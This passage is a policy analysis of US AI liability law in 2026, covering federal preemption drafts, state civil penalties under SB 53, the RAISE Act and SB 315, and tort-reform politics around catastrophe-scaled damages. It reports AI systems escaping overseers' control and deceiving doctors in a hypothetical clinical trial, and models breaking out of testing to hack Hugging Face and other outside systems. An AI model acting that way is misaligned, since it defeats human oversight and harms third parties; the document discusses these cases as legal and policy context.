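Trahan had earlier worked with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on the Great American AI Act, a draft that poses a greater threat to state catastrophe damages. They released it on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it would block for three years state laws and rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development means anything a developer does or directs before deployment. The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft as of June 5, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers did not expect it to leave committee.

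The draft would spare laws of general applicability. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and state laws about what happens at or after deployment. So the legal source of an award could matter more than its size:

| State rule | Likely result during the three years |
|---|---|
| Negligence or product liability claim over the clinical trial | Survives |
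| Punitive damages for recklessness under general law | Survive, subject to any state cap |
| Court decision allowing punitive damages without recklessness in every industry | Survives as common law |
| Statute charging companies in any industry for uninsurable risks | Probably survives |
| AI-only sum for each unsafe release | Uncertain |
| AI-only multiplier for skipping required tests before release | Void |

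Suppose Virginia passed a law making developers owe $3.2 billion for releasing a system in the most dangerous capability tier, and exempted that sum from its cap. Plaintiffs would say the law regulates deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. The developer would reply that almost everything that determines the award happens before release, when it trains and tests the system, chooses the safeguards and learns which tier applies. A discount for safeguards tested in advance would strengthen the developer's argument, because the discount would be meant to change how companies develop AI.

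The plaintiffs have a somewhat stronger argument. Nearly every rule about releasing a product affects how companies make it, so the developer's reading would leave states little control over deployment. If the developer won this argument, the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence under general law and try to prove recklessness, but Virginia's cap would limit punitive damages to $350,000. That maximum is roughly 9,000 times smaller than the one that would apply if the plaintiffs won the argument, even if the jury heard the same evidence about the release.

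Weil sees one advantage of legislation in that a statute can apply to AI alone. Under the House draft, this would become a disadvantage, because federal law might override an AI-only statute but would not override a change to the general common law. A state could write its statute to cover any company that creates an uninsurable risk, including operators of chemical plants and virus laboratories. That would make the law easier to defend against preemption but give many more industries a reason to oppose it.

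Federal law can preempt even general state law. Federal rules once let carmakers introduce airbags gradually, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court held that Alexis Geier could not sue Honda for leaving one out of her 1987 car, because her claim conflicted with the gradual phase-in. The federal statute had a savings clause for common-law liability, but the Court held that the clause did not protect claims that obstructed a federal objective.

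The Great American AI Act would require federally licensed auditors to judge whether large developers had reduced catastrophic risk to "acceptable levels." A developer that passed could cite *Geier* to argue that a state may not impose billions in punitive damages for a risk the auditors accepted. Plaintiffs would respond with *Silkwood*, which allowed a state jury to punish Kerr-McGee even though the company operated under a federal license. Congress could strengthen the plaintiffs' position by stating that passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, or weaken it by stating that approval is meant to encourage the release of useful systems.

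Because the federal ban would last only three years, it could lead to disputes over systems released before it expired. If a developer released a system in the second year and it injured people in the fourth, the developer would object that the state's multiplier had no force at the time of release. A state could avoid most of this dispute by applying its law to systems that developers continued to offer after the ban expired.

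### Bills that could block more

The Senate was negotiating a broader bill in September 2026. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not published any text as of September 14.

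The effect of an override would depend on its wording. A ban on "state AI laws" might reach only statutes written for AI, or it might cover every state claim about an AI system. If the federal duty of care let injured people sue, they would have a federal negligence claim. If only the government could enforce that duty, and the override reached state tort claims, injured people could have no claim at all.

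Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product and an error causes harm. PYMNTS reports that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish the system's key design specifications and a model card describing the system. The bill's text expressly displaces state claims covered by the immunity but preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, so punitive damages available under existing law would often survive. The bill would block punitive damages under a state law that imposed them without fault, at least where the error arose from a professional's use of the system.

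In the clinical trial, the developer could claim this immunity if doctors were using the system in their professional work. The participants would argue that the system had deceived the doctors too, so the harm did not come from an error in professional services. If the participants lost that argument, they could lose their compensation as well as the $2 billion.

A moratorium proposed in the 2025 budget bill would have gone even further, barring states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including liability rules, according to PYMNTS. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

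The proposals compare like this:

| Proposal | Latest known status | Effect on catastrophe-scaled damages |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025 | Does not authorize them, but lets states do so |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Blocks them in cases about professional use, unless the developer was reckless or worse |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft, not formally introduced as of March 20, 2026 | Probably leaves state versions alone |
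| Great American AI Act | Draft, not formally introduced as of June 5, 2026 | Could block AI-only state versions for three years |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In negotiation, with no text as of September 14, 2026 | Could block state versions, depending on the wording |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Promoted on September 30, 2026, with conflicting reports about introduction | Probably leaves state versions alone |
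| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of October 7, 2026 | Adds strict liability, with an unclear effect on state versions |

Any of these bills that does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### What a federal law would have to say

Congress could authorize catastrophe-scaled damages by adding one section to a bill like the AI LEAD Act. The section would let people injured in a near miss recover a fixed sum for the unsafe release, on top of compensation and without proof of malice or recklessness. Congress should specify that the sum reflects the danger to the public and that the developer pays it only once per release, however many courts hear the claims. Otherwise, a national claim could produce dozens of $3.2 billion awards for one mistake.

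Congress would have to decide what happens to state punitive damages for the same release. If California plaintiffs could collect $2 billion under state law and $3.2 billion under federal law, the developer would pay for the same risk twice. Subtracting one award from the other would solve this without overriding state law.

If Congress preferred to leave the amount of punitive damages to the states, it would need a more specific savings clause than the ones in these drafts. A clause that protects "common law" or "generally applicable law" preserves the lawsuits people can already bring. To protect a state multiplier, the clause would have to cover state laws that set damages specifically for AI developers, including damages based on how the developer trained and tested the system before release.

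## Can civil penalties do the work of punitive damages?

A legislature could also leave the law on private lawsuits unchanged and have the state punish developers through civil penalties, which a public official recovers for the government when a company breaks a statute. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such penalties for large AI developers, with maximums of $1 million to $3 million per violation. A developer that would owe $2 billion under Weil's formula might pay a $1 million penalty instead, or nothing if it had followed its own safety plan.

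### How the two tools differ

| | Punitive damages | Civil penalties in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | An injured person | The attorney general |
| What they must prove | Liability for an injury, and usually malice or recklessness | One of the failures listed in the statute |
| Who sets the amount | A jury, subject to caps and review by judges | A court, based on severity, up to a maximum |
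| Who gets the money | The plaintiff, though some states take a share | The state |
| Must someone be hurt first? | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for deterrence. If only one unsafe release in ten injures someone, the $2 billion target requires a $20 billion punitive award, which could bankrupt the developer. If inspectors could discover half of all unsafe releases, whether or not anyone was hurt, a $4 billion penalty would have the same deterrent effect.

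Civil penalties also avoid some legal obstacles. State caps limit the punitive damages a plaintiff can recover, so they probably would not apply to penalties owed to the state for breaking a statute. The federal rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit is also less of a problem, because an attorney general sues on behalf of the public. The state would still have trouble basing a penalty on risks to people outside its borders, and any penalty would have to satisfy the Excessive Fines Clause.

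### What the three states penalize

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They also may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

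New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists almost the same failures but sets a higher maximum for repeat violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a penalty for not having an annual independent audit. Its framework and audit duties start in 2028.

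The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophic harm, has a penalty clause too:

| Law | What it penalizes | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Private suits over violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Failing to publish, report or follow the framework, and misleading statements | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No, except by whistleblowers over retaliation |
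| RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | No |
| SB 315 | The same, plus failing to have an audit | The same as New York | Attorney general | No |
| ARCH Act (model) | Violations connected with catastrophic harm | $5 million per violation, with no maximum for harm to critical infrastructure | Attorney general | Yes, by people who suffer catastrophic harm |

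Illinois also lets its emergency management agency charge $1,000 a day when a developer fails to file a statement about its ownership and contacts.

Early versions of the California and New York laws set maximum penalties about ten times higher than the current ones. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general seek court orders, which the current penalty section does not mention. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pushed the penalties down and calls the resulting stakes "modest."

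The smallest developer that faces these penalties takes in $1 million of revenue in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion in annual revenue does so in about ten minutes. Breaking the law could even be cheaper than complying. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue has promised a safety test that would delay a release by two weeks, and the delay would cost it a tenth of its revenue over that period. Running the test would cost about $1.9 million, while the maximum penalty for skipping it might be $1 million.

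### Following a weak plan costs nothing

All three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). None sets a maximum level of risk, so a developer can create a very large risk without owing a penalty.

Suppose one developer's framework allows it to release a system with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and it follows the framework. A second developer promises ten tests, runs nine, and releases a system with a 0.002% chance. The first created 100 times as much risk but would owe nothing, while the second could owe $1 million, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

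SB 53 limits this problem a little, though the developer still decides how much risk to accept. A framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. An obviously weak framework could embarrass the developer, and injured people could use it as evidence in a tort suit, since the act preserves other remedies.

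In the clinical-trial example, the system escaped its overseers' control and people were badly hurt. That is probably a critical safety incident under the California and Illinois definitions, which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." The developer would have to report the incident, but it would owe no penalty for releasing the system if it reported on time and had followed its framework. If it had skipped a promised test for deception, it might owe California $1 million, a tenth of what it would owe the participants in compensation.

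California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer than SB 53 to penalizing the risk itself. It would have let the attorney general sue over a violation of any provision, including its duty of reasonable care, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties only for the listed failures.

### The ARCH Act's uncapped clause

The maximum penalty in Tsalidis's ARCH Act is larger, but it appears to apply only after catastrophic harm, so it would not cover most near misses. If an AI system killed 100 people and a court counted one violation, the $5 million maximum would come to $50,000 per death. The developer's liability to the families would be far more important than the penalty.

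The bill also leaves unclear what would count as a violation. It makes developers strictly liable but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. A developer could argue that having to pay for an accident does not necessarily mean it violated anything.

The exception for critical infrastructure has more potential. After a brief power cut, the attorney general could ask for $2 billion, arguing that the shutdown could easily have lasted for months. No other clause in the four texts could support a penalty that large for a single violation. But the bill gives the judge no method for choosing the amount, so the developer would have strong arguments that it lacked fair notice and that the fine was excessive.

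### How many violations?

Reaching $2 billion would take 2,000 violations under SB 53, or 668 under the New York and Illinois maximums. Whether that is possible depends on what a court counts as a violation, which SB 53 does not define for this purpose.

Suppose the developer in the clinical trial skipped five tests that its framework required, supplied the system to 200 customers, and reported the incident 100 days late. The maximum could be any of these:

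| What counts as one violation | Number | SB 53 | RAISE Act or SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each skipped test | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each day the report was late | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |
| Each customer | 200 | $200 million | $598 million |
| Each skipped test for each customer | 1,000 | $1 billion | $2.998 billion |

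The right-hand column applies the higher maximum to every violation after the first, even in the same lawsuit. A court might instead reserve the higher maximum for a developer that had already paid a penalty.

Courts would probably use one of the counts in the first two rows. Illinois legislators set a daily penalty for missing ownership statements but not for late incident reports, which suggests they wanted a late report to count once. The higher counts would also be a poor measure of danger, as a count of deceptive messages would be.

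Consumer protection law could cost OpenAI far more than a statute written for AI catastrophes, even though its maximum penalty per violation is much lower. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection law, among other remedies. At that maximum, 200,000 violations would bring the total to $2 billion. ChatGPT probably has more than 200,000 users in Florida, so the total could pass $2 billion if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

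### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the act basically requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." The attorney general's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

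A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. The hack was probably not covered because losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that do actual harm, which excludes many near misses. By late August, OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

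California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and accusing it of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Some of those accusations might fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but that would add at most $1 million per statement.

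The suit shows that a state can act within months and without waiting for someone to be injured. It also shows how much an investigation depends on the company's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. SB 53 is meant to reduce that dependence by protecting employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general.

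### Should one official decide?

Public enforcement avoids windfalls such as $20 million for a plaintiff who lost $100,000. It also puts one official, the attorney general, in charge of the whole case, with the ability to consider the public interest and ask for a single penalty. In private suits, the first plaintiff to win can use up the punitive damages that others hoped for, and plaintiffs can accept a small settlement that ignores the danger to everyone else.

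But the attorney general can choose not to sue, or can settle for a small sum to keep a large employer, as Oregon did with Freightliner. An attorney general's office also has few people who understand advanced AI and must divide its time among many other kinds of case. If it does nothing, no one else can seek the penalty under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Private plaintiffs are harder to discourage when billions of dollars are available, and their lawyers usually work for a share of the award.

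A state could combine the two approaches by letting a whistleblower sue for the penalty if the attorney general declines, as under the False Claims Act. It could also charge developers a fee to pay for enforcement, including technical investigators. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering SB 315.

### What a penalty scaled to risk would require

Raising the maximum penalty in SB 53 to $2 billion would mostly increase the punishment for late reports and broken promises. To penalize unsafe releases, the statute would have to make them violations. It could, for example, bar developers from releasing a system in a dangerous capability tier unless outside evaluators had confirmed that specific safeguards worked. Each release would count as one violation. The law would also need to cover dangerous systems that a developer uses only internally, because a system can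 escape before release.

The size of a civil penalty should depend on the risk, but SB 1047 tied its maximum to the cost of the computing power used for training. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer would have had to spend $20 billion on training to owe $2 billion for a first violation.

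Measuring the risk is harder. Weil doubts that governments could tax AI risk as they can tax carbon dioxide, because the effect of a ton of carbon dioxide on the climate is fairly well understood, while the risk added by a particular decision at an AI company is much less clear. This objection is weaker against a penalty, because the state would have to estimate the risk only for the releases it challenged. But if the state sued before any failure, the court would have less evidence. The expert survey that Trout proposes could set the amount for each tier. Illinois's auditors could not supply the estimates under current law, because their job is to check whether a developer followed the rules and its own framework.

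Unlike Weil's punitive damages, a penalty for missing safeguards would also give developers little reason to reduce risk further once they had the required safeguards. Weil argues that regulation can make companies adopt known safety practices but is bad at making them look for better ones. A developer that had every required safeguard would owe nothing, even if a serious risk remained. The state could also charge for that remaining risk, but that would be the tax that Weil considers impractical.

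Finally, the statute would have to say where the money goes and how the penalty affects private suits. SB 315 sends penalties to a fund named for the attorney general. If the attorney general's office can spend that money, the prospect of a $2 billion penalty would give it a strong reason to exaggerate the risk, so a separate fund would be safer. Courts should also subtract the penalty from any later punitive damages for the same danger.

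## Who would support or block such legislation?

Damages scaled to a possible catastrophe would face experienced opposition from the business groups that won today's caps on punitive damages and from the AI companies that would have to pay. Trial lawyers and some AI safety organizations are the most likely supporters, but current bills mostly address harm that has already happened. Democratic victories in November 2026 improved the chances of a federal AI liability law, though such a law would probably only make compensation easier to win.

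### Forty years of tort reform

The campaign for caps grew out of an insurance crisis. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, insurers' losses soared and liability coverage became hard to buy, according to Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers. Legislatures responded by limiting punitive damages and compensation for pain. The American Tort Reform Association, founded in 1986, has campaigned for such limits alongside insurers and the US Chamber of Commerce.

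Between 1986 and July 2023, 33 states passed laws restricting punitive damages, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Tort Reform Record* (2023), although its contents page lists 32. In four states, courts had struck down these laws and legislators had not replaced them. The association counts stricter standards of proof and split trials as well as caps, so its total is higher than the number of states that cap awards, which is 24.

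Most of the caps came in three waves:

| Period | Examples of caps passed or revised | What courts did later |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | Alabama, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Nevada, Virginia | Struck down Alabama's in 1993 |
| 1995–1999 | Alabama again, Alaska, Florida again, Illinois, Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina | Struck down Illinois's in 1997 |
| 2003–2005 | Arkansas, Idaho, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana | Struck down Arkansas's in 2011 and limited Missouri's in 2014 |

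Tort reformers have been persistent. In Alabama, six years after the state supreme court struck down a $250,000 limit on punitive damages, legislators passed a higher cap that is still in force. Legislatures have also repealed some of their own punitive damages laws, including three split-recovery statutes between 1988 and 1997.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which conservative state legislators and businesses draft model laws, offers states a bill that restricts punitive damages. Its *Punitive Damages Standards Act* (2018) limits them to twice compensatory damages and requires clear and convincing evidence. It also rules them out for products that a government agency approved or that comply with government regulations. A defendant that did not intend serious injury could owe punitive damages only if it knew that its conduct "will result" in such an injury, so knowing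 of a 0.2% risk would not be enough. Weil's proposal is nearly the opposite, since it would drop the malice requirement and allow awards of 200 times the loss.

Trial lawyers, who represent injured people, and consumer groups have led the opposition to limits on punitive damages. They argue that juries need freedom to punish companies that regulators miss. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors tort reform, says trial lawyers' political spending has helped weaken, delay or reverse reforms in Texas and Florida. Both sides have money, long experience and a direct financial interest in the result.

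### Recent changes in both directions

Florida's 2023 law shortened the deadline for negligence suits from four years to two and usually bars recovery by plaintiffs who were mostly at fault. Gen Re reports that lawsuit filings in the state fell 20% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that more than 40 car insurers have asked to lower their rates since January 2025. As an insurer, Gen Re has an interest in calling this a success, and the drop in filings does not show whether the suits that were not filed were weak or strong. But voters notice lower premiums, which helps reformers in other states.

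Georgia followed in 2025 with a law that splits trials into three phases, covering fault, then compensation, then punitive damages and lawyers' fees. It sets no new caps. In September 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals let an injured driver present evidence of his injuries in the first phase. *Appeals Court Throws a Wrench into Part of Georgia’s 2025 Tort-Reform Law* (Rabb, 2026) quotes a defense lawyer who considers the ruling contrary to the law's intent. An AI developer might likewise fail to keep testimony about catastrophe out of the early phases.

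Other recent reforms also don't address punitive damages. Oklahoma revived a cap on compensation for pain. Arkansas, whose constitution forbids most caps, limited damages for medical expenses to the amounts actually paid or still owed, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *2025 State Tort Reform Enactments* (2025).

Some states have made it easier to recover damages. Illinois has allowed punitive damages in most wrongful-death cases since August 2023, so the family of a pharmacy customer like Leonard Kulisek could now seek them. *2025 Civil Justice Update*, by Behrens (2026), who represents corporate defendants, reports that Montana is doubling its cap on compensation for pain in medical cases by the end of the decade. Two Ohio appeals courts have refused to apply a similar cap to particular plaintiffs.

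Governors have blocked several larger expansions. In 2025 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill to widen wrongful-death damages. That December New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a similar bill for the fourth time. Those bills would have compensated families for losses they had suffered, which is much easier to win support for than making a company pay for a disaster that did not happen.

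The vetoes suggest that Democratic control of a state is not enough to enact such legislation. Illinois may be the most promising state for Weil's proposal, because it has no general cap on punitive damages, recently expanded them, and has passed the country's first audit requirement for large AI developers. Yet its legislators also considered SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability.

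### What the AI groups want

The debate over AI has brought new money into this old dispute. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums, spent $79 million to support or oppose AI in 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

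An AI developer may support safeguards and still oppose large jury awards. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal safety bill for risks involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. A developer can reasonably prefer one federal agency to juries in fifty states, and Anthropic would be a likely defendant under Weil's plan.

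Parents' and consumer groups mostly want people to be able to sue over chatbots. Giella reports that Fairplay, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote the model legislation behind New Jersey's A5607. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the AI LEAD Act, the federal product liability bill, because liability gives companies a reason to consider safety throughout design. Weil makes the same argument about incentives, but these groups can point to identifiable victims, many of them children.

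Established business groups tend to oppose private lawsuits and are wary of civil penalties. In its *AI* commentary on the state's 2025 AI bill, the Texas Civil Justice League welcomes the absence of a private right to sue but complains that penalties could "stack up" and that a politically ambitious attorney general could abuse them.

State attorneys general want to keep their power over AI companies. Forty of them, from both parties, urged Congress in May 2025 to reject the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The attorneys general of Florida and California have since sued OpenAI. State attorneys general would probably oppose a federal law that blocked state damages, but they have more reason to promote penalties they can seek themselves.

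None of these positions directly addresses damages for an unrealized catastrophe, so the last column here is a guess based on what each group has supported or stands to lose:

| Group | What it has sought | Probable view of catastrophe-scaled damages |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national rulebook | Strongly against |
| OpenAI | The Illinois shield, and later a stronger SB 53 | Against |
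| Anthropic | Federal oversight of the largest risks | Against large jury awards, less clear on fixed sums |
| Future of Life Institute | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | In favor |
| Parents' and consumer groups | Product liability for chatbots | Sympathetic, but with other priorities |
| Trial lawyers | Fewer limits on suits and awards | In favor, unless the law restricts fees or other claims |
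| Insurers and business groups | Fewer suits and smaller awards | Against |
| State attorneys general | State authority over AI | Mixed, with a preference for civil penalties |

### What the elections changed

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. In an earlier Democratic primary in New York, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

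The election results provide little evidence of how voters feel about lawsuits. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor, and dozens of local votes to limit data centers. Trahan sponsors AI bills and has reason to read the results as support for AI rules. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A vote against a data center may also be about electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of support for billion-dollar punitive awards.

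The new majorities matter more than the campaign spending. On November 4, Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by President Donald Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, which would be very hard to get for a bill he had attacked as a gift to trial lawyers.

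Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong bill on advanced AI in early 2027, partly because Trump may change course and AI companies may soften their opposition. He thinks strict liability for developers may even be possible. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should instead produce light regulation. Both could be partly right if Congress passes safety testing requirements but leaves out the more contentious liability provisions.

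Democrats plan to pursue liability. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan will push legislation to clarify that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully, and a separate bill on independent testing. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass each year. A multiplier would be a poor candidate for such a bill because opponents could easily explain it in a sentence and demand its removal.

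### Near misses became news

Charging AI developers for near misses was politically difficult before 2026 because few people had heard of one. That year, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. These did far less harm than a capable system out of control could do, so they are much better examples for Weil than an imaginary clinical trial.

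Legislators reacted quickly but did not propose punitive multipliers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their tools did things their designers had not intended.

Trahan's planned update to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan safety bill from the summer of 2026, would require developers to report near misses as well as critical incidents. This requirement could help Weil's proposal even without changing damages law. Regular reports would show whether near misses are common enough for punitive damages to deter catastrophes. If Congress let plaintiffs obtain the reports, injured people could also use them as evidence. Developers would have good reason to oppose giving plaintiffs that access.

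Weil's proposal would address compensation and catastrophic risk together, while Congress has so far mostly treated them as separate subjects. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on October 7, 2026, Trahan released her liability draft and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee separately presented a framework for catastrophic risks.

### The price of a federal deal

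Industry groups badly want Congress to override state AI laws. Safety advocates could demand federal liability in return, but they might have to accept that states would lose the power to authorize damages scaled to potential catastrophes. That would be a bad trade for Weil if the federal claim allowed only compensatory damages.

Democrats now have less reason to accept federal preemption. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Trahan was calling earlier attempts to ban state AI laws for ten years a near "disaster" and praising those laws as a blueprint. This is not a complete reversal, because the two proposals differ greatly in scope. Hashim also expects the next bill to override fewer state laws. The 2026 elections may have helped Weil's idea most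 by keeping the states' options open.

### Why this remedy is hard to pass

A handful of companies would bear nearly all the cost of catastrophe-scaled damages. Leading the Future started with about $100 million, a twentieth of the $2 billion award in the clinical-trial case. Developers could therefore spend far more than they did in 2026 and still save money by blocking the law. An ordinary voter would gain only a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, so few people would have a reason to call a legislator.

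Trial lawyers partly offset this imbalance, because they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars from one case. But such cases might be rare, and the lawyers could decide that they would earn more from laws that make product liability suits easier or ban forced arbitration. Their support would also help opponents present the law as a windfall for lawyers.

The size of the awards is another problem. Risk & Insurance's *Tort Reform Making Some Progress in Forestalling Massive Jury Awards* (2026) calls a verdict of $10 million or more "nuclear" and one of $100 million or more "thermonuclear." The clinical-trial award would be 20 times the "thermonuclear" threshold. A legislator would have to defend an award of that size to people who think juries already award too much, and would also have to explain that the catastrophe never occurred.

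A fixed sum for each unsafe release would answer some of this criticism, since the jury would not choose the amount. If the statute made a developer pay only once per release, it might also meet the American Tort Reform Association's demand for federal legislation to prevent repeated punitive awards. The association would still object to punishment without malice.

A few other features could reduce opposition or attract support:

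- **A revenue threshold** would keep most startups out of the fight. California and New York already use $500 million for their main safety duties. The threshold would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, but such a company probably could not pay a $2 billion award anyway.
- **A share for the state** would appeal to legislators who need money. It would also weaken trial lawyers' support, as the reaction to Schwarzenegger's plan suggests.
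- **Required insurance** would bring insurers new customers and give them a reason to inspect developers' safety practices. But California and New York do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so the statute would have to make an exception or call the payment something else. Insurers would also want a firm maximum.

The threshold seems the most useful of these provisions because it removes opponents and gives supporters little to dislike. The state's share and the insurance requirement might lose about as many votes as they gain.

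### Which liability laws look likelier?

More reporting duties and civil penalties are the most likely outcome, because three states already have them and Trahan's next bill would build on the same approach. Legislators can also pass them without settling the old argument about juries.

Product liability has the broadest support among laws that would help injured people sue. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares AI to a defective toy car, an argument people can accept without believing that AI poses catastrophic risks. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that similar bills are making progress in Illinois, New York and other states, although some states would instead protect companies that follow recognized risk management practices.

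The AI LEAD Act would let more people sue AI companies, but it draws partly on a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a leading tort reform group, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This borrowing doesn't guarantee the group's support, but it gives Republicans a more familiar starting point than Weil's formula.

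Strict liability for harm done by AI agents is less certain but plausible, because the 2026 hacks made the problem easy to understand and Trahan already has a draft. Ordinary punitive damages may also appear in narrow laws on deepfakes or children's chatbots, where legislators can cite deliberate or reckless wrongdoing.

Legislation authorizing catastrophe-scaled damages is much less likely to pass in the next two years. No major group appears to have made it a priority, and even sympathetic legislators have easier bills to pass first. Public opinion could change after a frightening near miss. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters in a report republished by Claims Journal that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition to AI regulation.

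But a crisis could also lead to a new cap. If a jury in a state without a cap awarded billions under existing law and insurers stopped covering AI companies, developers could argue, as cap supporters successfully did in the 1980s, that large verdicts were making insurance impossible to buy. The incoming Democratic majorities make a federal cap unlikely for now, but a state worried about losing a developer might pass one.
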